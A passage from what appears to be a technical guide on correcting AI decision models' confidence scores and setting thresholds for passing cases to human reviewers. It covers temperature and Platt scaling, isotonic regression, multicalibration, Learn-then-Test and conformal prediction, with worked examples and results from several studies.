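|---|---|---|
| Errors on real decisions | 22–23% | 35–47% |
| The model's own errors on activity logs | 0–14% | 30–40% |
| Errors caused by an outdated summary | 0% | 3–9% |

On the real decisions, when a confidence threshold handed over as many questions as the trained option, accuracy on the remaining questions was still 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher with the threshold. The trained option did better on unfamiliar material. When Yang and colleagues set a threshold on two sources of questions and applied it to a third, the two Kev models handed over between 9% and 32% of questions, instead of the intended 15% or so. For another open model, JevK5, the threshold was below 0.50, the lowest possible confidence on a yes/no question, so it handed over none of the yes/no questions about medical research. It caught 2% of the errors, compared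 with 71% for the trained option.

Neither method caught many of the errors caused by an outdated summary. The training labels marked questions that a model had got wrong from correct material. Training on them taught the model to recognise difficult questions, but not easy questions with a false statement in the state, because the labels included no examples of those.

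## Correcting the scores with labelled examples

A developer who has labelled examples can correct a model's confidence scores without retraining it. The developer uses the examples to fit a formula that turns each score into a more accurate one, then applies the formula to every later case. The usual methods differ mainly in how many numbers they fit. Fitting more numbers can remove more kinds of error, but it requires more labels and makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

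| Correction | Numbers fitted | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Scores that are too extreme, or not extreme enough |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The same, plus scores that are too high or too low overall |
| Isotonic regression | One per step of a staircase | Any error, as long as higher scores still mean a higher true share |
| Base-rate correction | 1, the new share of "yes" cases | A change in how common "yes" is |

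### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature. A yes/no probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds become the square root of 9, which is 3, and the probability falls to 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 9², or 81, and the probability rises to 0.988.

Customers of a hosted model can't see the raw scores, but they can adjust the probabilities instead. Rafe and Das prove that raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the raw scores by the temperature T. For the ticket about the crashing app, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 means taking square roots, which gives 0.173, 0.975 and 0.141. Dividing each by their total gives 0.13, 0.76 and 0.11.

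To find the best temperature, a developer tries many values and keeps the one with the lowest average log penalty on the labelled examples. Rafe and Das tried 120 values between 0.2 and 20. A single number is hard to overfit, but this can happen when there are very few labels. If a model is right 90% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 labelled answers are all right. If they are, the lowest temperature tried has the lowest penalty, and the correction pushes the confidence of nearly every later answer towards 1.00.

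A temperature also leaves a yes/no probability of 0.50 unchanged, so it can't fix a model whose "yes" probabilities are too high across the whole range.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second number, which moves all the scores up or down. It turns the line used to measure the calibration slope into a correction:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of the returned probability.

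Temperature scaling of a yes/no answer is the special case where a is 0 and b is 1/T. The earlier example of 100 test tickets shows how allowing a to vary can improve the fit. The model was right on 80% of the answers it gave a confidence of 0.90 and on 65% of those it gave 0.60. A temperature of about 1.6 turns 0.90 into 0.80, but it also turns 0.60 into 0.56, which is further from the observed 65%. Platt scaling with a = 0.45 and b = 0.43 matches both shares. But two adjustable numbers can always be chosen to fit two points, and 26 right answers out of the 40 given 0.60 are weak evidence that 0.60 was too low.

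Isotonic regression sorts the labelled answers by score and finds the share that are correct at each level. Wherever a higher score has a smaller share of correct answers than the score below it, the method merges the two levels, and it repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. It doesn't assume that the shares follow any particular curve.

| Confidence | Right, out of 20 | Share right | Corrected probability |
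|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The answers at 0.80 were right less often than those at 0.70, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a corrected probability of 0.65 (26 right out of 40). The staircase gets more steps with more data and can follow almost any shape, but with little data it follows the noise. If only three labelled answers have a confidence above 0.97 and all three are right, every later answer above 0.97 gets a corrected probability of 1.00. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005) that Platt scaling generally did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 1,000 labelled cases.

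Both methods were designed for yes/no answers. For a choice question, a developer can apply them to the top option's confidence, treating each answer as right or wrong. This takes far fewer labels than a separate correction for each of 77 intents, but it leaves the other options' probabilities uncorrected.

### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the share of "yes" cases has changed, a developer can correct each score by converting it to odds, multiplying by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones, and converting the result back to a probability. A phishing score of 0.80, calibrated when half of all emails were phishing, became 0.17 this way at a company where 5% are. In this example, the correction is the same as Platt scaling with b fixed at 1 and a at −2.94.

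The correction needs only enough labels to estimate the new share, but that can still be a lot when the answer is rare. Suppose the company labels 200 random emails and finds that 10 are phishing. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.0%, which puts the corrected probability between 0.09 and 0.28.

The base-rate correction also requires scores calibrated at a known base rate, and nobody outside TypeSafe knows the base rates in Jev's training data. A developer would therefore fit Platt scaling on local labels first, then use the correction when the share of "yes" cases changes later.

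### A small label budget

Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, measured how many labelled examples it takes to fit a temperature, using Verne's own run of 1,232 messages from Banking77, a public set of banking queries with 77 intents. Jev's overconfidence on these messages was mostly in the middle of the confidence range. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.00, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.70, only 44% were right.

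Over 50 random splits of the messages, a temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels, the median ECE was 0.058. Evidently 50 labels are enough to fit a single temperature, and the remaining error must have other causes. Some of it is probably chance, and some arises because one temperature can't correct the whole range of scores. Answers scored 1.00, for example, don't change at all, because the probabilities of their other options are rounded to 0. A more flexible correction might make better use of the extra 350 labels.

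Fifty labels can't cover all 77 intents, so we can't tell from this result whether the corrected scores are right for any particular intent. A correction can also be unnecessary. Rafe and Das found that a fitted temperature lowered Jev's ECE only from 0.033 to 0.032 on workflow decisions, and left it at 0.032 on requests to an assistant.

### The Texas crash reports

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* tested correction on real records. Texas police record a crash in coded fields, such as a code for driver fatigue, and in a written narrative. Jev answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives for about $30 in total. The researchers then checked its answers to the 16 yes/no questions against two references.

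The first was the coded fields, which cover nine of the questions. They are available for every crash but often omit things that the narrative mentions. For the second, three coders with graduate training in transport safety labelled 400 narratives. They were given the same definitions as Jev and told to label what the narrative stated, not what probably happened. This produced 2,416 usable judgements. A random sample would have contained few medium or high scores, so the researchers picked narratives partly by Jev's scores and then weighted the judgements to match the full set. Because of the weighting, the 2,416 judgements carry about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

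Jev's measured accuracy differed greatly between the two references. On whether a driver had used drugs, its agreement was 0.48 with the coded field and 0.96 with the coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an officer describes drug use without coding it, a correct answer from Jev counts as a false alarm against the coded field. The calibration errors were much closer, with a median ratio of 1.0 between the two references. This is probably because most of the error came from the many narratives that don't mention the factor. Both references mark these narratives as "no", and Jev's scores for them were a little too high.

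Measured against the coders, Jev's probabilities weren't extreme enough, with a fitted slope of 1.63. They were also too high on average, which the fitted intercept of −0.82 accounts for.

| Probability from Jev | Corrected with a = −0.82, b = 1.63 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 |

The correction raises probabilities above about 0.79 and lowers those below it. Most narratives don't mention any given factor and have low scores, so the correction lowers the average probability. The slope alone would have raised 0.80 to 0.91, but the intercept cancels nearly all of that increase.

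To test the correction, the researchers fitted it on half of the narratives and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this 50 times. They kept all the judgements about one narrative in the same half, so that the correction was never tested on a narrative it had been fitted on. The ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069 with both Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling left a slope of 0.97, but isotonic regression left a slope of 0.77, so its probabilities were now too extreme, which suggests some overfitting.

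They also fitted a separate Platt correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 "yes" labels. The median ECE for these questions fell from 0.026 to 0.003. ECE fell for every question except the one about vehicle defects, where it rose from 0.032 to 0.034. Jev had missed nearly half of the defects, and a correction can't separate missed defects from sound vehicles with the same low score.

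The labelling took each coder about 3.4 hours, which is a small amount of work for a state agency. Finding enough examples of rare answers is harder. Only 0.2% of narratives mention a pregnancy, so a random sample would need about 10,000 narratives to contain 20 that do. Even with sampling by score, five questions had too few "yes" labels for their own correction.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no decision interface and had to write out its probabilities as text, needed no correction. Its ECE was 0.0027, lower than Jev's after correction. But it found only 81% of the factors that the coders had marked, compared with about 92% for Jev.

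#### What the corrected probabilities are for

The researchers used the corrected probabilities to estimate how many injury and fatal crashes the coded fields had missed. The fields attribute 28,057 such crashes a year to nine factors. Summing Jev's corrected probabilities over crashes where the field was blank added another 10,747. For phone use, the count rose from 732 to 2,066.

There are probably fewer extra crashes than that. The researchers fitted the correction on all kinds of narratives but added up probabilities only where the field was blank. At the same score, a factor is less likely to be present if the officer didn't code it. The coders confirmed 99% of Jev's positive answers where the field agreed and 59% where it didn't. The confirmed share also varied by factor, from 90% for phone use to 15% for unbelted occupants.

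The researchers also calculated how many of Jev's positive answers a person would have to read. An ordinary error target is useless for rare factors, because a program that flags nothing would meet it. They considered only flagged narratives, those with a probability above 0.50, and required that 90% of the flags accepted without review be right. The program accepts the most confident flags, down to a threshold that meets this target, and people read the remaining flags.

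With the coders' labels as the reference, people would have to read only 0.8% of flags across all the questions. Six questions needed no review, but people would have to read 72% of the flags for vehicles going the wrong way. On narratives not used to set the threshold, 90.6% of accepted flags were right, though the true figure could be as low as 84%. The coders' labels leave out 49 unclear or disputed judgements, and counting all of those as errors would raise the overall share of flags to be read to 6.9%.

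If the coded fields were the reference, people would have to read almost every flag for eight of the nine factors, or about 62,000 narratives a year in total. An agency that used its existing records to save on labelling would therefore plan for far too much review. Platt scaling doesn't change the budget for a single question, because it doesn't change which narratives have the highest scores.

### What a correction can't restore

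Jev gave the right intent a score of 0 in 6.2% of Islam's messages. Temperature scaling cannot raise these scores, because 0 to any positive power is still 0. A developer can replace the zeros with a small minimum, but every other intent that was rounded to 0 then gets the same value, so the scores cannot be used to tell which of them is right.

Rounding to 0 or 1 is also a problem for search engines, which use a model's score as the probability that a passage answers a query. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with the judgements of human assessors from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. With a rating question, Jev gave 1,006 of 2,786 query and passage pairs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those were wrong. A correction can raise all the zeros together, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

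Correcting the scores with labelled examples can't make a model better at telling cases apart. Zhuang and colleagues fitted Platt scaling for Jev and for MiniLM, a small model built to rank search results.

| Searches from 2021 | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| MiniLM | 0.503 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.766 |

Ranking quality here is the chance that a random relevant passage scores higher than a random irrelevant one. MiniLM's probabilities were far worse than Jev's before the correction and about as well calibrated after it. But the correction didn't change MiniLM's ranking, so its scores are still less useful than Jev's.

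In extreme cases, a correction lowers the ECE by removing nearly all the information from the scores. Rafe and Das found that both versions of the open model Laya ranked the answers to yes/no questions about workflows worse than chance. A fitted temperature cut the multilingual version's ECE on workflow decisions from 0.279 to 0.044, but only by pushing its probabilities towards an even split between the options. Its accuracy stayed at 35%. Jev's pooled ECE on the four social-science tasks fell from 0.251 to 0.038, but a program that accepted the most confident tenth of its answers would have got at least a fifth of those wrong.

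With more than two options, applying a temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose one ticket has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two teams, and another has 0.58 for one team and 0.14 for each of three others. At a temperature of 0.5, the first ticket's confidence becomes 0.69 and the second's 0.85. The new ranking may be better or worse, but each ticket's top option stays the same, so the model makes the same mistakes.

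### Using a correction on new material

Zhuang and colleagues fitted their correction on 2,257 pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to other material. The table shows the results for Jev.

| Material | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches from 2020, same collection of passages | 0.198 | 0.118 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| Searches from 2021, new collection | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.147 |
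| Four collections from other subject areas, average | 0.175 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.214 |

The correction still worked two years later on a new collection of passages, but in other subject areas it made the average ECE and Brier score worse. One likely reason is that those collections defined "relevant" differently. In the TREC data, a passage that was related to the query but didn't answer it counted as irrelevant, whereas in the other collections a passage with the lowest positive grade counted as relevant. Log loss still improved in all four collections, probably because the correction made confident mistakes less extreme.

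A developer who rewords a question should also refit the correction before trusting the new scores. When Zhuang and colleagues reworded theirs, Jev's uncorrected Brier score on the 2021 searches ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each wording, the Brier scores were within about 0.01 of each other. The wording therefore affected the scale of the probabilities much more than their ranking.

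The number of options also matters. The built-in temperature that badly worsened Kev-9B's calibration on 150 intents lowered its ECE from 0.295 to 0.138 on the social-science tasks, which have two to six options. On Banking77, which has 77 options, Kev-9B's ECE was 0.243 with the built-in temperature, even though its training data included that dataset.

A developer can undo a known temperature by reversing the calculation. In the earlier example with 150 options, the top option had a probability of 0.18 at a temperature of 2.30. Raising every probability to the power 2.30 and rescaling them to sum to 1 restores the top option's original 0.95. The reversal needs unrounded probabilities. If the service had rounded them to two decimals, each of the other 149 options would have had 0.01 instead of 0.0055, and the top option would have come out at 0.84. For Kev-9B, removing the old temperature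 gave an ECE of 0.051, and fitting a new one on the 150 intents was only slightly better, at 0.046.

A temperature fitted on other tasks seems to improve calibration less than one fitted locally. Rafe and Das cite an evaluation by Ibrahim and Zaki in which a transferred temperature lowered Jev's median ECE on social-science tasks from 0.157 to 0.121. Local labels gave a much larger drop, from 0.251 to 0.038, but the sets of tasks differ, and pooling several tasks makes the local result look better than it is.

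### Separate corrections for groups

A single correction adjusts all equal scores by the same amount, so it can't fix both languages when answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right 70% of the time on Welsh tickets and 91% on English ones. The simplest remedy is to fit a correction for each language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues similarly refitted thresholds for each language. But a separate fit is unreliable for a small group, because 50 labelled Welsh answers leave the true share of correct answers uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way.

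In the Texas audit, questions with fewer than 20 "yes" labels had to share one pooled correction, which can be badly wrong for an unusual question. The coders agreed with only 29% of Jev's flags for unbelted occupants. The pooled correction lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.31 and gives higher probabilities a higher corrected value, so even the weakest of those flags would end up above 0.29.

A compromise is to move each group's correction part of the way from the shared value towards the group's own results, and further when the group has more labels. For a group with n labelled answers at a given confidence, the weight on its own results can be n / (n + k), where k is the chance variance of a single answer divided by the true variance between groups. At a confidence of 0.90, the chance variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the true share of correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.05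 across languages, the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and k is 0.09 / 0.0025 = 36.

| Labelled Welsh answers at 0.90 | Right | Weight on the Welsh results | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

A group's estimate stays close to the shared value of 0.90 when it has five labels, and depends almost entirely on its own labels when it has a thousand. The method reduces the average error over many groups by assuming that each group is roughly like the others, so the groups that differ most get too little correction until they have plenty of labels. If the true share for Welsh is 0.70, for example, the estimate based on 50 labels is still eight points too high.

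### Multicalibration

Tickets can belong to several groups at once, such as Welsh tickets and tickets from business customers, and a correction for one group can upset another. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed a standard that covers overlapping groups. The developer lists the groups and chooses a tolerance α. For every listed group S and every score v, the condition is

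| P(yes | score = v, case in S) − v | ≤ α,

apart from combinations with too few cases to matter. Their algorithm looks for a combination of group and score that breaks the condition, changes the score of those cases to the observed share of "yes", and repeats until it finds no more.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 tickets a 0.70 probability of being refund requests, and 700 of them are. The listed groups are Welsh tickets, business tickets and the full set of tickets, and the tolerance is 0.05.

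| Tickets | Number | Refund requests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, personal | 700 | 550 (79%) | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| English, business | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Welsh, personal | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Welsh, business | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The algorithm first finds that 50 of the 100 Welsh tickets are refund requests and lowers their score to 0.50. Next it finds that 100 of the 200 business tickets still at 0.70 are refund requests, and lowers the score of all 200 to 0.50. Of the 700 tickets left at 0.70, 550 are refund requests, so their score rises to 0.79. The business tickets now all have a score of 0.50, and 45% of them are refund requests. This difference is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

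The process has to stop eventually, because the average Brier penalty can't fall below zero and each change lowers it by the share of tickets changed times the square of the gap. The first change lowered it by 0.10 × 0.20² = 0.004.

The final scores meet the standard for every listed group, but Welsh business tickets, which nobody listed as a group, have a score of 0.50 when only 20% are refund requests. The scores for personal Welsh tickets also got worse, since their original score of 0.70 was exactly right. Listing Welsh business tickets as a group would fix both problems here, but each further group needs labels. If a group makes up 5% of tickets and its scores are spread evenly over ten levels, a random sample needs 20,000 labels to put about 100 at each of the group's score levels. When many small combinations of group and score level are checked on the same labels, some will probably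 appear to fail the standard by chance. Listing more groups also doesn't help with the first ticket about a burning home battery, because no labelled tickets resemble it.

Multicalibration doesn't always improve on ordinary training. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested it on tables, images and text in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, so further correction helped them little. Multicalibration did help models that were initially poorly calibrated, as well as large vision and language models, though ordinary corrections sometimes achieved much of the same benefit.

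Hansen and colleagues tested models that had learned each task from labelled examples of that task, so their result may not apply to a general decision model answering a developer's own question. The models that Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested had about the right confidence on average in English but were overconfident in other languages. A developer who has checked only English tickets therefore can't conclude from Hansen and colleagues' result that the Welsh scores are right.

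## Setting thresholds and passing cases to people

If a decision model's probabilities are calibrated, a company can calculate the threshold for passing a case to a person from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of a review. If they are miscalibrated, using a threshold calculated this way can do more harm than always taking the model's top answer, and the company needs labelled cases to find a threshold that works.

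### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong action costs the support company £20 and a review costs £1. Acting on an answer with confidence p has an expected cost of £20 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of a review when p is above 0.95. The program should therefore act on answers above that threshold and send the rest to a person. In general, if a wrong action costs w and a review costs r, the threshold is 1 − r/w. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

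The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 3% of cases wrong, each review costs £1 plus an expected £0.60 for mistakes, and the threshold drops to 0.92.

It also assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose 1,000 answers lie above the threshold, with an average confidence of 0.97. The company expects 30 errors, which would cost £600, or £400 less than reviewing all 1,000 answers. If only 90% of the answers are right, the 100 errors cost £2,000, or £1,000 more than reviewing them all.

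Accepting the model's answers without review can save money overall but lose money on a small group. Suppose 950 of the answers are for English tickets, with 24 errors, and 50 are for Welsh tickets, with 10 errors. The errors cost £680 altogether, less than the £1,000 it would cost to review every ticket. But the Welsh errors cost £200, and reviewing all the Welsh tickets would have cost only £50.

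### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Some mistakes are worse than others, and a program can account for this by calculating the expected penalty for each option and choosing the option with the lowest. Sharma and colleagues tested this on TypedBench's ticket priority question, which has five levels. They set the penalty at 2 per level for a priority that was too low and 1 per level for one that was too high.

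Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40, and that wrongly choosing level 2 costs 2 while wrongly choosing level 3 costs 1. The expected cost is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 for level 2 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for level 3, so the program picks level 3 even though level 2 is more likely. But if the model is underconfident and level 2 is actually right 90% of the time, the true expected costs are 0.20 for level 2 and 0.90 for level 3, so the program has picked the option with more than four times the expected cost.

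| Model | Cost of taking the top answer | Cost of choosing by expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, trained on typed decisions | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya, English | 12,740 | 11,840 |

The costs are per 10,000 decisions. Choosing by expected cost more than doubled Jev's cost, and most of the tickets whose level it changed had been right before. It clearly helped the two smaller Kev models, but Laya's gains could be due to chance. Moving away from a model's top answer does less damage when that answer is often wrong. Even so, the lowest cost among the weaker models, 5,000, was more than four times the cost of taking Jev's top answers.

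Temperature scaling might not be enough to fix this. Sharma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 0.66 to Jev's ticket priorities. That temperature changes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.65 and 0.35, and the program would still choose level 3.

The phishing question is a more extreme example. Sharma and colleagues assumed that a missed attack does as much harm as 20 false alarms, so a program should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Because Jev was underconfident, it put nearly all legitimate emails above that threshold, and the program flagged 498 of 500 emails. About half of the emails were legitimate, so roughly 250 of the flags were false alarms. Jev's top answers were wrong on only about eight of these emails. Even if all eight had been missed attacks, they would have done no more harm than 160 false alarms.

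### The default threshold of 0.5

Developers often skip the calculation and use the default threshold of 0.5 for yes/no questions. In an example from *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success a score of 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 catches no failures.

To see how much the threshold matters in practice, Saha gave six decision models 100 logged conversations from an AI apartment leasing agent that answers enquiries and books viewings. People had already labelled each conversation, and the models had to find the ones with an error, such as a failed booking. Saha then chose the threshold for each model that best balanced precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain an error, and recall, the share of errors that the model flags.

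The default threshold worked worst for Liquid AI's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and tuning it improved them more than it improved the three strongest models. But tuning couldn't make up for poor ranking. Saha wanted precision and recall to both be at least 80%. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's service could each reach that at some threshold, but the other models, including Jev, couldn't.

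A hundred conversations are enough to show that 0.5 is a poor default for some models, but too few to set a threshold precisely. Even if every conversation had contained an error, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Saha also weights precision and recall equally, so a company that loses much more from a missed error than from a false alarm should choose a lower threshold.

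### The risk-coverage curve

A developer with labelled cases can compare all possible thresholds by sorting the answers by confidence and accepting them from most to least confident. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of errors among the accepted answers (the risk) against the share of cases accepted (the coverage). The table shows four points on such a curve for 1,000 invented tickets, again with costs of £20 and £1.

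| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Risk | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | £760 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | £720 |
| 0.90 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% | £870 |
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | £2,200 |

Because an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the company should stop lowering the threshold when more than 5% of the answers it is about to add are wrong. Keeping the average error rate across all accepted answers below 5% doesn't ensure the lowest cost. A threshold of 0.90 meets that target but costs £150 more than a threshold of 0.95, because 15 of the 150 answers it adds, or 10%, are wrong. The Texas crash study used an average target to work out its review budget, which is reasonable for a legal or contractual limit but doesn't minimise cost.

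The shape of the curve depends heavily on the task. Rafe and Das found that Jev could accept 93% of requests to an assistant before the risk exceeded 5%, but only 13% of workflow decisions. Its expected calibration error was almost the same on both tasks, so one could not have predicted the difference from that figure.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, kept the threshold fixed at 0.90 and tested Jev on a wider range of tasks. Before the test, they predicted that on the median task, accepted answers would be at least 85% accurate and make up at least 15% of the total. Accepted answers made up 37.6% of the total, well above the predicted minimum, but were only 81.5% accurate.

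| Task | Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.90 or more |
|---|---|
| Recognising figures of speech | 97.5% |
| Features of Indian English | 92.2% |
| Who holds power in a discussion | 64.4% |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 61.1% |
| Empathy in peer support | 38.3% |

Jev's calibration error on Indian English was 0.063, the lowest of any model Ibrahim and Zaki tested. They had expected its calibration to be worse there than on similar tasks, because a model trained on business decisions has probably seen little Indian English. On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.90, but these answers were hardly more accurate than the 37.1% base rate they report. A developer who relied on intuition about which tasks are unfamiliar would have worried about Indian English instead of empathy.

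### Learn-then-Test

A threshold that just meets a target on one set of labelled cases can easily miss it on another. Rafe and Das chose Jev's threshold for workflow decisions on separate data, aiming for a 5% error rate, but 5.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, adds a safety margin so the developer can state how likely the threshold is to meet the target.

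Rafe and Das fixed 50 candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled data. For each candidate, they counted the accepted answers and the errors among them. They then calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. If that probability is very small, the true rate is almost certainly lower, and the candidate passes. The developer uses the lowest passing threshold because it accepts the most cases.

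Testing 50 candidates creates 50 chances for a bad one to pass by luck. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 10%, Rafe and Das divided it among the candidates, so each had to pass at a probability of 0.10 / 50 = 0.002. Under this strict test, a candidate that accepts 300 labelled answers can have at most 4 wrong, an error rate of 1.3%. Even with no errors, a candidate needs at least 122 accepted answers to pass, because 0.95¹²² is the first power of 0.95 below 0.002.

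The guarantee therefore greatly reduces coverage. On requests to an assistant, Jev's coverage fell from 93% to 52.8%, and only 0.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. On workflow decisions, its coverage fell from 17% to 8.3%. Gemma 4 31B, read through its option letters, had no guaranteed coverage on either task, because nearly all its top probabilities were so close to 1 that no threshold could separate them.

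With more labelled answers, the company can use a lower threshold and still have the same guarantee. A candidate threshold that accepts 3,000 labelled answers instead of 300 can pass with about 115 errors, a rate of 3.8%.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most common form of the method, instead guarantees how often the set of options it returns contains the right one. This rate is usually also called coverage, but we call it set coverage here to distinguish it from the share of cases accepted.

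Hullman, Wu and colleagues set out the steps in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). Suppose the support company wants 90% set coverage and has 99 labelled tickets that were not used in training. It scores each ticket as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right team, so the score is high when the model was badly wrong. The company sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new ticket includes every team with a probability of at least 0.15.

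A ticket with probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 has only billing in its set, so the program can act on it. A ticket with 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 has both billing and technical support in its set, so it goes to a person.

The method works because the new ticket's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90, and in that case the set includes the right team. This is true even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or not sensible, though a poor model produces larger sets.

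The guarantee covers all tickets, including those passed to people. If the program acts only on sets with one option, at most 10% of all tickets get a wrong automatic answer. But if half of the tickets go to people, as many as 20% of the automatic answers could be wrong. Rafe and Das used Learn-then-Test to limit the error rate among the accepted answers instead.

A prediction set also may not be the best thing to show a reviewer. Hullman and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which of its members is more likely, whereas a calibrated probability lets the reviewer weigh the options against their consequences. A doctor shown a set of three diagnoses has to find another way to choose among them.

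#### The assumption behind both guarantees

Both methods assume that the labelled cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A random sample of last month's tickets is exchangeable with the rest of that month's tickets, but not with next month's if the company repairs the billing fault or starts selling home batteries. The guarantee then no longer applies, and neither method detects the change.

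Hullman and colleagues mention two ways to relax the assumption. A developer who knows how the mix of cases has changed can give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Alternatively, the program can keep adjusting its threshold based on which of its recent sets were wrong, but this requires the right answers to arrive soon after the decisions. Neither method helps with a kind of case that is entirely missing from the labelled data.

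### What an average guarantee leaves out

Even when the assumption holds, 90% set coverage is an average over all tickets, and like an overall calibration error, it can hide a much worse result for Welsh ones. Companies would naturally prefer a guarantee for each individual ticket:

P(the set contains the truth | the case is x) ≥ 0.90, for almost every x.

Hullman and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk in 2012 and by Barber and colleagues in 2021 that no method can achieve this without assumptions about the data, except by returning sets too large to be useful. The labelled data almost never contains the exact ticket in question, so it would look the same whether the right team for that ticket was billing or sales. A method that has to work in both situations must include both teams in its set and, by the same reasoning, nearly every other option.

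So a vendor is wrong to describe a conformal set as a personalised measure of uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues found this mistake in published medical applications. A developer can get a guarantee for each group it lists in advance, such as languages or types of customer. As with multicalibration, each listed group needs its own labelled cases, and unlisted groups get no such guarantee.

### A separate threshold for each language

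In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) measured the downsides of guaranteeing coverage for each group. They trained a simple text classifier to sort news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa, then applied conformal prediction with a target of 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels predicted for an article should include the correct one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all the languages, coverage averaged 90.2% but varied widely between languages.

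| Language | Set coverage with the shared threshold | Articles sent to people with a separate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

Separate thresholds brought set coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. They also raised the accuracy of automatic Somali labels from 79.5% to 94.4%, but people had to read 42.9% of Somali articles instead of 9.5%. Across all 16 languages, the share sent to people rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%, so most of the extra work was in a few languages.

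With only 20 labels per language, the method gave the right set coverage on average, but the result for any one language depended largely on chance, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. In theory, about one language in 14 would have set coverage below 80%. The program also sent 17.5% of news articles to people, compared with 10.9% when Vangala and Navya used all the labels they had set aside for this. The standard deviation fell to about 3 points with 100 labels per language and 2 points with 200, and they recommend using between 100 and 200.

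Vangala and Navya got worse results when the labels came from a different part of the data. Their second task was judging the sentiment of tweets, and its data had been published as separate development and test sets. When they chose thresholds on one and measured set coverage on the other, coverage dropped to 87.9% on average and to 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic. After they mixed the two sets and split them at random, coverage returned to 90%. The published sets evidently differed, though they belonged to the same collection and had the same labels. A company that calibrates on last year's tickets could easily face a larger difference.

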